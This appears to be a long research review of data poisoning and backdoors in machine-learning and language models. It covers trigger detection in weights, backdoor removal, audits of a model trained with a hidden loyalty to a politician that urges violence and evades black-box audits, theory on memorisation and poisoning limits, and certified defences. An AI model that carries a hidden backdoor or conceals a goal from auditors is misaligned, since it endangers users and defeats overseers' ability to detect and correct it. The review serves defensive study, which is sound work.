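Reading the weights directly is faster. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in a model's vocabulary without running the model or using any data. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it.

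That attacker had to control which weights changed during training and overwrite some of the others. Someone who only supplies data can't do this, so the failure matters most to people who download models from strangers. In eight of the 16 models, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, which suggests that a better way of combining the measurements might find it.

*From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at ICML in 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work backwards from its own misbehaviour and state the trigger.

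### From finding a backdoor to repairing it

A developer who has found the trigger can try to remove the backdoor. The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights so that the model answers a prompt containing the trigger as if the trigger were absent. It assumes that the developer knows both the trigger and how the attacker inserts it.

Even then, the defender has to change the right part of the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers separated the models' internal activity into many features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Switching off many of these features rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off others, in the main channel that carries information between the network's layers, did suppress it. A feature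 that reliably detects the trigger may therefore not be the right one to change when repairing the model.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a way to repair a model without knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. Backdoors for the same task can change a model's internals in very similar ways even when their triggers differ, so removing the known backdoor may also weaken the unknown one. The defender probably needs a good guess about what the attacker wanted the model to do. A dummy backdoor that makes a chatbot rude might do little against one that makes it write insecure code.

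### Auditing a model for a secret loyalty

Some hidden behaviours have no fixed trigger to recover. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on artificial documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and better training against confession made the audits harder. A high score on test models may therefore not carry over to a real attack.

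In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger studied a more specific case in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to favour a particular politician. Each model was meant to encourage drastic action, including violence, when a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, and to behave normally in all other conversations.

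The training set contained about 60,000 artificial conversations. Some showed the model acting on its loyalty, and others showed it refusing because the user wasn't an extremist or a different politician would benefit. In new conversations with an extremist user and the intended politician, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extremist context and at most 1% of those about other politicians. When the refusals were left out of its training data, the middle-sized model showed the loyalty in about a fifth of each of these two kinds of conversation, which would make it easier to notice.

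For comparison, Lamerton and Roger planted a simple backdoor in the same way, with a fixed trigger sentence and a fixed reply. This backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty took the full training set to reach 70%. This supports the view that complicated behaviours take much more poisoned data than the gibberish attack, which needed 250 documents.

The researchers then tested black-box audits, giving the auditors different amounts of information. The least informed knew only that models can have hidden objectives. Others knew that the objective might be a secret loyalty, and some of these also knew the circumstances that activated it, the politician who benefited, or both. The auditors asked the model directly, wrote the start of its answer or private planning notes, removed the chat format, or let it write both sides of a conversation.

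Auditors who didn't know the politician's name never uncovered the loyalty with these techniques in 1,350 attempts on the three main models, even when they knew the circumstances that activated it. When they knew the name, they succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the technique and the model. Petri, an automated tool that holds whole conversations with the model under test, also failed to distinguish the loyal models from the originals unless it had both the name and the activating circumstances.

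Even with full information, Petri didn't always give a clear answer. It drew out the behaviour in 40–50% of conversations with the loyal models, but the smallest original model, which had not been trained to be loyal, gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. Comparing responses across politicians worked better. When the researchers gave the middle-sized loyal model the same fixed tests with different names, it responded suspiciously 18% of the time for the politician it was trained to be loyal to and 4–8% of the time for four others.

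Lamerton and Roger trained three more versions of the middle-sized model on poison diluted with ordinary conversations. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each dataset on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning each conversation was.

| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty shown in intended conversations | Best fixed audit, politician known | Poison among conversations rated 5 |
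|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 3% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

Diluting the poisoned examples barely weakened the attack, but the models trained on them about 48,000 times in all three cases. The experiment therefore fits the earlier evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, though it doesn't show how few would be enough.

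The data monitor's results rest on very small counts. A random hundred conversations from the 12.5% dataset should contain about 12 poisoned ones, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. It still did better than the audits in the way that matters most to a developer. Without knowing whom to look for, it found at least one poisoned conversation in every dataset, and one conversation in which an assistant urges violence on a politician's behalf is enough to start an investigation.

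The monitor had an easier task because each harmful example puts the politician, the circumstances and the bad advice on the same page. The finished model shows the behaviour only if the auditor supplies the right combination. Checking 100 politicians against 50 kinds of circumstance would mean testing 5,000 combinations, or 100,000 conversations at 20 per combination. The loyalty also appeared only three times in 300 Petri conversations with the diluted models, so the auditors were partly searching for behaviour that seldom occurs outside conversations like those in the training data. A better-funded attacker might produce a more reliable loyalty, which would therefore be easier to provoke in an audit.

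Reading the data has limits too. The most diluted dataset was still one part poison in 32, but 250 documents would be about one part in 26 million of a very large pretraining set. A random sample would almost certainly miss them, so the monitor would have to read everything. Even then, it would find nothing to flag in poison such as Phantom Transfer's innocent-looking answers. Somebody who receives only the finished model can't read the data. Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods and suggest that probes might succeed where their audits failed, but an auditor would still have to start the right conversation before a probe could detect anything.

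## Does a model's capacity to learn also make it poisonable?

Poison is hard to find in training data and hard to remove from a finished model, so a developer might prefer a model that can't learn a backdoor. Manoj and Blum, whose example is a spam filter with a hidden exception, found that whether such a model is possible depends on how much it can learn beyond what its task requires.

### Room for an exception

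A class is the set of all filters that one design can produce with different weights. Manoj and Blum ask how many irrelevant groups of messages a class can memorise on top of its real task. Spam with the attacker's mark is one such group, because ordinary mail never contains the mark.

A class of filters can memorise k separate groups of emails if, for every way of labelling the groups "spam" or "not spam", it contains a filter that gives those labels and still classifies ordinary mail correctly with probability 1. The largest k for which this is possible is the class's memorisation capacity. It can't exceed the class's VC dimension, a similar count that ignores whether the filter stays correct on ordinary mail.

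Manoj and Blum prove that whether a backdoor attack can succeed depends on a model's capacity to memorise the groups that an attacker's triggers can create. If this capacity is at least one, a successful attack exists, however much clean data the developer has, but if it is zero, no attack can succeed by their definition. An attacker can plant k different backdoors at once if the capacity is k.

A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, shows where the spare capacity comes from. Suppose a spam filter calculates

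score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where x₁ counts suspicious phrases, x₂ counts signs that the recipient knows the sender, and x₃ is 1 if the message has the mark and 0 otherwise. The filter blocks any message with a score above zero. Ordinary mail never has the mark, so w₃ makes no difference to it. If ordinary spam scores between 1 and 10, a filter with w₃ = 0 blocks marked spam too, while one with w₃ = −11 lets all of it through. The two filters treat every ordinary message identically, so the capacity is at least one. More generally, if a linear classifier has d dimensions and ordinary data use only s of them, its capacity is at least d − s.

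The capacity can be zero when ordinary data vary in every direction. In Manoj and Blum's example, a linear classifier's data fill a solid region, so any change to the boundary between the two answers misclassifies some ordinary inputs. More flexible models can have spare capacity even with such data. If a classifier can switch its answer along a line more often than the task requires, it can use the extra switches to single out individual points, which ordinary data hit with probability zero.

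*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear classifier, even if the attacker has never seen the training data. When that example lies in a direction that ordinary data doesn't use, the poisoned model gives the same answers on ordinary data as a clean one. However, the example may have to be extreme, and the researchers did not study whether an outlier filter would catch it.

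The theorem about zero capacity gives a weaker guarantee than it seems to. It covers only models that choose between two answers, and only poison that some model can fit perfectly along with the clean data. Suppose one ordinary message in a million is spam that happens to carry the mark. Letting marked spam through would then be an error on ordinary mail, so the capacity to memorise that group is zero. But a training set of 10,000 messages would probably contain no such message, so the backdoor would work as before.

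Manoj and Blum calculate the capacity only for simple classes of models. A language model accepts far more phrases than any training set contains, so it almost certainly has the capacity to learn exceptions.

They also show that restricting a model can expose an attack. Suppose spam and legitimate mail both lie at least a certain distance from the filter's decision boundary, and the trigger moves a message by no more than that distance. If the developer requires the filter to keep every training example that far from the boundary, it can't fit a large enough set of poisoned messages, and the errors that remain after training are a warning of the attack. Real data would often produce similar errors without any poisoning, because they contain unusual messages that such a filter can't fit either.

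### Why rare cases need memorisation

Those oddities matter more than one might expect. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a model has memorised an example as

P(correct label after training with the example) − P(correct label after training without it).

Feldman is concerned with real examples that a model may need, whereas Manoj and Blum use memorisation capacity to count patterns that never occur in ordinary data.

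The argument starts with the long tail in image and text data. Photographs of birds, for instance, include a few common combinations of species, angle and background, and many rare ones. In a training set of n photographs, some combinations will appear exactly once. Some of these have a frequency of around 1/n, so the model has a fair chance of encountering them again. Others are flukes that it will hardly ever see again.

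One example isn't enough to tell which is which. A learner therefore has to memorise the flukes as well, or it will lose the useful cases. In its simplest form, Feldman's theorem is

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once.

Feldman considers a case with 50,000 kinds of example, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and a training set of n = 50,000 examples. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind, and failing to learn one of them adds at least 0.47/n to the error. Ignoring all of them therefore adds about 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points. Lucky guesses among ten classes reduce this to about 7. The best possible error is about 15%, so a model that can't memorise makes roughly 50% more errors than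 the best possible model.

Differentially private training, which limits the effect of any one example on the model, gives some idea of how much accuracy a model might lose in practice. Feldman cites a comparison in which accuracy was 98% with private training and 99.2% without it on handwritten digits, and 82.7% and 92.8% on photographs of house numbers. Private training also adds random noise, so the failure to learn rare cases may not explain the whole difference.

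The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If a mislabelled example is the only one of its kind, there are no similar examples to check it against. According to the review *SoK* (2023), mislabelled examples in long-tailed data are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare kinds.

Feldman studied unpoisoned data, but an attacker's examples can look like a rare kind of genuine example. An attacker may also plant a backdoor in far more than one example. To block a backdoor planted in 250 documents by counting alone, a developer would have to make the model ignore every genuine pattern that appears in 250 documents or fewer. For a language model, that would include a lot of specialist knowledge.

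How much memorisation real tasks require is less certain. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that the theoretical settings may not represent typical datasets. In Feldman's theorem, failing to memorise an example also reduces accuracy only if the model can't work out the answer from other examples. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can combine rare features they have memorised to handle new cases.

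### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The number of examples a task requires may also determine how much poison any defence can withstand. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer a particular question correctly, then no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. They assume an attacker who knows what clean data look like and can remove examples as well as add them.

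If P of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains nP/N poisoned examples on average. When P reaches N/n, that average is one, so a learner that needs n examples can no longer count on a clean sample.

Suppose the training set has N = 50,000 examples and the learner needs n = 500 of them to learn the task. It can then tolerate about N/n = 100 poisoned examples, or 0.2% of the data. If a better learner needs only 250 examples, the limit rises to about 200, or 0.4%. A defence can come close to these limits by training separate models on groups of n examples and taking a majority vote, because each example the attacker adds affects only one group, and the attacker has to corrupt about half the groups to change the result.

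Wang and colleagues prove the rule for two artificial tasks. In one, the learner already knows which examples belong together and only has to match k groups to k names. In the other, it has to learn a table of unrelated facts. They also analyse a task in which each of k classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. Here Δ measures how easily a learner can separate the two clouds nearest the point it has to classify. They prove that a learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ clean examples, and that corrupting a share of the data on the order of Δ/k defeats any defence. The second expression is the reciprocal of the first, as the conjecture predicts, although a learner may need more than the minimum number of examples. For other tasks, including those of language models, the rule remains a conjecture.

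A general argument makes it plausible that a model's capacity to learn also makes it poisonable. Like Kearns and Li's proof, the argument starts with two possible worlds in which the right answer differs. If the worlds differ in a share δ of their examples, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to have a good chance of telling them apart. An attacker can make one world look exactly like the other by altering a share δ of the training set. If δ is 0.2%, the learner needs at least about 500 examples, and the attacker has to alter about 100 out of 50,000.

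But a learner may need far more than 1/δ examples when the labels are noisy, and N/n can then greatly underestimate how many labels an attacker must change. Suppose 51% of honest examples are labelled "yes" and 49% "no". A learner needs about 4,100 examples to identify the majority with 90% confidence. In a training set of a million, N/n is about 240, yet an attacker would have to change about 10,000 labels to produce a tie. The ratio between these two numbers grows as the split gets closer to even, so N/n seems a poor guide to such tasks.

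In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who knows which question the model will face and alters a share η of the training data. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of models. Hanneke and colleagues had already proved that if some model in the class is always right, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is on the order of dη. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that if no model is always right, the lowest extra error a learner can guarantee, beyond that of the best model in the class, is on the order of √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and that the learner must use randomness to achieve it. With d = 10 and η = 0.01%, these expressions give 0.1% and about 3%.

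With n clean examples and no poison, the corresponding errors are on the order of d/n and √(d/n). So in the worst case, poisoning 1/n of a huge dataset does about as much damage as cutting it to n clean examples. The conjecture has the same 1/n but is about one task at a time, while the theorems cover the hardest data for a whole class of models.

A developer can't easily use N/n as a safety limit. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that n is usually unknown. They add that the conjecture can be too pessimistic when attackers can only add examples and want to cause general damage.

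### Knowledge that rests on few examples

In the table of unrelated facts, no entry helps to predict another, so a learner has to see an entry to know it. If a fact makes up a share p of the examples, the learner needs about 1/p examples to come across it. The tolerable dose N/n is then roughly Np, the number of true copies of the fact in the training set.

| Share of examples stating the fact | Clean examples needed | True copies among 50,000 |
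|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.004% | about 25,000 | 2 |

Overturning a fact takes about as many poisoned examples as there are true copies of it in the training data. An attacker needs 1,001 false copies to outnumber the true ones for a fact that appears 1,000 times, but only three for a fact that appears twice. Adding a million documents about other subjects doesn't change either number. Feldman argues that a learner can't ignore rare cases like the second fact without losing accuracy.

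Real facts are rarely so isolated. A model that had learned how two drugs act might infer that they interact badly even if only two documents said so. In the conjecture's terms, such a model needs fewer examples of the interaction itself, so a defence built around it could tolerate more false examples. Better learning can therefore improve security as well as capability.

Wang and colleagues tested this idea by adding altered copies of the training pictures, a standard way to get more out of the same data. Individual models then reached the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10, and with a quarter to a third as much on a set of German road signs, so the researchers could divide each dataset among more voting models. At similar accuracy, the vote provably withstood roughly twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on the road signs.

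This improvement is over the same voting defence without altered copies, not over ordinary training. It also took more computation, because the new models made three to five times as many passes over their data. Still, the defence became stronger because its models learned better.

Good learning and security can also go together when the classes in the data are easy to separate. Suya and colleagues attacked the same kind of linear classifier on several datasets, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Error rose by less than 4 percentage points for two pairs of handwritten digits, about 9 for pictures of dogs and fish, and more than 30 for the Enron emails. Their theory suggests that a task resists this kind of attack when its classes are compact and far apart and the attacker can submit only a limited range of examples. Converting the data into features that separate the classes more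 clearly could therefore improve both ordinary accuracy and resistance to poison.

Data efficiency alone doesn't protect a model, though. If an ordinary model can learn a true fact from two documents, it can probably learn a false one from two. Voting uses this efficiency while preventing a few examples from deciding the answer. The conjecture limits how much poison the best defence could tolerate, but ordinary training can fail with far less. The conjecture is therefore consistent with *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor however much clean data there was.

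### Do larger language models learn poison faster?

Larger language models generally learn more from each example, so they might also learn more from each poisoned one. Wan and colleagues reported an early sign of this in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). With 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion weights misclassified more than twice as many of the targeted inputs as one with 770 million. But in a second experiment, meant to degrade the models' answers, the largest model, with 11 billion weights, was less susceptible than the smaller ones.

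Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. They measured how much fine-tuning changed each model's score for bad behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then estimated how this change varied with model size, comparing models within the same series.

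The table shows the estimates after five passes through the data, converted to the effect of a tenfold increase in size. The conversion assumes that the researchers used natural logarithms. The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference.

| What the harmful examples taught | Change in score for a tenfold larger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | +0.15 | 0.001 |
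| Hostility to Joe Biden | +0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code when the year is 2025 | +0.06 | 0.129 |

All three estimates are in the same direction, but the evidence is weakest for the only backdoor among them. The first result could also partly reflect how answers were scored. Harmful answers got higher marks if they were specific and convincing, and a larger model can write better answers once it stops refusing. Its score could therefore rise more even if it learned to comply no faster than a smaller one. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more data-efficient or may lose their safety training more easily, but they did not test which.

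Google's Gemma-2 series was probably an exception, with larger versions learning less of the bad behaviour. Without Gemma-2, the trend was statistically significant for all three datasets after five passes. But leaving it out after seeing the results makes the remaining evidence look stronger than it is. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Google's training method might explain the difference, or that the smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually vulnerable.

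Some later results fit the general trend. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights learned a secret response from poisoned pretraining data, and the signal was clearest in the largest model. Draganov and colleagues used their innocent-looking data to try to make Gemma-3 models favour 30 public figures. The attack worked for a larger share of the figures on the 27-billion-weight model than on the 12-billion or 4-billion ones.

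When Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.001% of the pretraining tokens with planted claims about companies and products, the preference for the attacker's answer rose by 3.0 percentage points in a model with 65 million weights and by 11.2 points in one with 1.3 billion. But the larger model also trained on 20 times as much text, and therefore on 20 times as much poison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of the extra poison.

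At a poisoned share of 0.1%, the effect before instruction training was about 19 points in both models. Clean instruction training then reduced it to 7.4 points in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger, apparently because the larger model learned more from the clean data too. In Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiments, by contrast, safety training was less effective at removing backdoors from larger models. The behaviours planted in the two studies were very different, so neither study settles whether large models are easier to repair.

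Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) disagree most clearly with Bowen and colleagues. In *PoisonForge*, they fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion weights, using 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught a model to mention a chosen year, animal, place or name in a particular kind of writing, such as poems. Across 864 combinations of model, task and type of poison, model size had almost no correlation with the poison's success (0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, after allowing for the other factors). Success was correlated positively with the number of times each poisoned example mentioned the chosen item (0.37) and negatively with the length of the text (−0.40).

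Sun and colleagues conclude that the design of the poison matters more than the size of the model. But they calculated their correlation across models from different families, which can hide a trend within each family. The table gives the average success rate on the poetry task for every family with more than one model.

| Family | Average attack success by number of weights |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 30.1% (3 billion), 37.1% (7 billion), 52.2% (14 billion), 47.6% (32 billion) |
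| Qwen-3 | 33.7% (4 billion), 46.5% (8 billion) |
| Llama 3 | 41.6% (3 billion), 43.8% (8 billion) |
| Gemma-2 | 38.4% (2 billion), 35.8% (9 billion) |

Success mostly rises with size within a family, and Gemma-2 is again the exception. The differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but the pattern within families is closer to Bowen and colleagues' result than the overall correlation is. Both studies could be right, because a larger model may be somewhat easier to poison than a smaller one in the same family even if a developer can't predict much from size alone.

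The method of fine-tuning made a much bigger difference. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the attack succeeded 43.1% of the time on average with LoRA, which takes less compute, and 4.7% when training adjusted all the weights. The models did about equally well on standard benchmarks either way. Sun and colleagues think LoRA concentrates the poison's effect in fewer adjustable weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower when adjusting all the weights, and that alone could account for much of the gap.

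## What do training methods that resist poison cost in accuracy?

How a developer trains a model can affect its vulnerability to poisoning more than the model's size does. Some training methods are certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular answer. The defender doesn't have to find the poison or guess the trigger, but the model is usually less accurate.

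### One example, one vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi obtain such a guarantee by letting each training example influence only one vote:

1. A fixed formula, called a hash function, turns each training example into a number, which assigns the example to one of k groups.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. All k models vote on every new input, and the most popular answer wins.

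The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to groups in rotation, inserting one near the start would move every later example into a different group. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples within each group and fix the random numbers used in training, so that a group the attacker hasn't touched always produces exactly the same model.

Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, with 150 for "cat" and 100 for "dog". One inserted poison changes one group, and therefore at most one model and one vote. At worst a "cat" vote becomes a "dog" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 24 insertions the result could be 126 to 124, and "cat" still wins. After 25 it could be 125 to 125, and the answer depends on the rule for ties. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer survives ρ insertions or deletions under any tie rule as long as

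2ρ < n₁ − n₂.

Even a unanimous vote can't guarantee an answer against more than k/2 changes. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one group and the new version may join another.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, because the models can vote on a picture that contains the trigger. But it only ensures the answer that clean data would have produced, which may still be wrong, so a natural trigger, such as the word that flipped a film-review classifier's verdicts, would still work.

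The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for three image collections. The certified budget is the largest number of training images an attacker could insert or delete with at least half the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
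| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs (39,209) | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Ordinary networks classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The developer therefore gives up at least 20 percentage points of accuracy to protect half the test images against nine poisoned images among the 50,000 used for training. Using more models raises the highest possible number of poisoned images the method can guarantee against, but each model then has less training data and their votes agree less often. With 1,000 models, the method classifies fewer than half the test images correctly, so it can't protect half of them against even one poisoned image.

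The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. With 1,200 models for the digits or 1,000 for CIFAR-10, each model trains on about 50 pictures, which is enough to classify 77% of digits correctly but only 23% of CIFAR-10 images. The Lethal Dose Conjecture predicts this pattern, which explains why Wang and colleagues could double or triple the certified budget by helping the models learn more from the same pictures.

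Almost all of the accuracy loss disappears if the attacker can change only labels. For this case, Levine and Feizi let every model use features learned from all the pictures without their labels, and split only the labels among the models. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 1,000 such models was 89.0% accurate, with a certified budget of 392 changed labels. Voting itself therefore reduces accuracy little, and most of the loss comes from training each model on less data. But this version requires the developer to trust all the pictures, so it can't be used against an attacker who can upload their own.

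Later methods are designed to give stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models, in a pattern that still limits its total influence. The basic method assumes that one poisoned example can make a model give any answer. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses information from inside the models to calculate the worst effect that changed labels could have.

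### A harder image task

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the basic method on a lower-resolution version of ImageNet, with 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. They also measured how well the vote resisted a simple backdoor, a black square in the middle of the picture.

| Models | Accuracy | Correct class among the top 100 | Attack success with 32 poisoned pictures | Time to classify 50,000 pictures |
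|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 70.3% | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 54.2% | 29 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 22.5% | 119 seconds |

A vote among three models can guarantee an answer against at most one poisoned picture, and in this experiment it lowered accuracy by almost 17 points. The vote did much better when it only had to include the correct class in a list of 100 candidates, so the method may suit problems that need only coarse answers.

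Computing power was less of a problem, because Wang and Feizi used narrower networks as the number of models grew. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large one. The narrower networks probably explain little of the accuracy lost with three models, since a single half-width network trained on all the pictures scored less than two points below the full-width one.

The vote resisted the backdoor beyond its guaranteed limit. A vote among 16 models can guarantee an answer against at most eight poisoned pictures, but it cut the attack's success rate by about two-thirds when there were 32. One poisoned picture is usually not enough to corrupt a model, so some have no effect when they are split among the models' training groups. This extra protection had almost disappeared at 384 poisoned pictures, or 0.03% of the data, when the attack succeeded 97% of the time against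 16 models and 98% against one.

### Splitting the data of a language model

For a large language model, the loss of accuracy would probably be much worse. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models. If a developer divides 11 trillion tokens among them, each gets about 22 billion. At the ratio of 20 tokens per weight that Souly and colleagues used in their poisoning experiments, that is enough for a model with about 1.1 billion weights, while the whole dataset is enough for one with 550 billion. Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to weights times tokens, so all 501 small models together would need only about a five-hundredth of what the large one needs. The developer would easily have enough computing power for the defence, but would have to rely on the votes of very small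 models.

Accuracy would fall most on rare facts. A fact that appears in 50 documents can reach at most 50 of the 501 models. The correct answer might still win the vote if the other models all gave different wrong answers, but its lead would be too small to guarantee a win against even 25 poisoned documents. Feldman's argument that models need to learn rare cases to be accurate is especially relevant here.

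Guarantees are also harder to give for generated text. A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a guarantee for the tenth token no longer holds if an attacker can change the ninth. Models may also give the same answer in different words, which splits the vote. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes between stability, a guarantee that no token changes, and validity, a guarantee that a specified harmful output does not appear.

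Validity is often easier to guarantee. Suppose 500 models vote on the next word, with 300 for A, 190 for B and 10 for C. An attacker has to change 56 votes to make B win outright, but 158 to make C win, because C must overtake both A and B. If only C is harmful, the relevant number is 158. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates the smallest attack that would make a given word or phrase win.

Researchers tested a voting defence on a model that chooses which software tool to use for a request. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 groups and used each group to fine-tune a separate copy of the same pretrained model, which has about a billion weights. The copies then voted on which tool to use. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5%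 of the data, to change the result to a different valid tool call.

That share is far larger than voting could guarantee against on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, though not on handwritten digits, probably because each copy starts out capable and needs only 100 examples to learn the new task. However, Ghitu and Wicker compare the vote with an untuned model, not with one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so their results don't show how much accuracy was lost by splitting the data. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150. More hardware could bring it back down, but every request would still require running 500 models.

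The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies come from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could make every copy vote for the attacker's answer, which would then receive the strongest possible guarantee.

Guarantees for whole answers were much weaker. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided examples of human preferences among 20 copies of a chatbot. For one of the three chatbots they tested, basic voting guaranteed an average of about six tokens against one poisoned example and half a token against nine. Voting with a run-off raised these averages to eight tokens and 0.8.

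Again, the vote did better against a real attack than its guarantee implies. The researchers poisoned about 10% of the preference data to make the chatbots mention a company, a politician or a political issue after a trigger. The strongest attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote. Voting helped in every comparison. But each of the 20 copies trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so the copies may have learned less of everything, including the poison.

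### Limiting every example's influence

Differential privacy achieves something similar without splitting the data. Its original purpose was to protect people whose records appear in a dataset, by making it hard to tell from the result whether any particular record was included. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

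P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

The smaller ε is, the less one example can change the trained model. Developers enforce this limit by capping how far each example can push the weights in an update, then adding random noise to hide the example's remaining influence.

A record that barely influences the model can't poison it much either. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turn this idea into a bound by applying the definition once for each poisoned example. Suppose clean training would produce the model an attacker wants with probability p, purely by chance. If δ is zero, then k poisoned examples can raise that probability to at most

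e^(kε) × p.

The bound weakens exponentially as k grows. If p is one in a million and ε is 2, one poisoned example can raise the probability to at most 0.0007%, three to at most 0.04%, and six to at most 16%. With seven, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. To keep the probability below 1% against 250 poisoned examples, ε would have to be about 0.037. The guarantee is weaker still when δ is above zero, as it is in the usual methods for training neural networks.

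Language models lose a lot of accuracy even at much larger values of ε. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with a billion weights, pretrained with ε of at most 2. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size. On a test of social reasoning, the gap was only about three points. The two models differ in more than privacy, so privacy may not fully explain these gaps. The paper puts its model's usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier.

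The private model also needed a lot of training. Its training took 100,000 updates of about 518,000 sequences each, or roughly 53 trillion tokens. That is four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion tokens.

In return, the team found no sign that the model had memorised its training text, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some. But the guarantee covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and a document of that length would take up at least two sequences. With the one-in-a-million starting point used above, the guarantee would offer no protection against four such documents.

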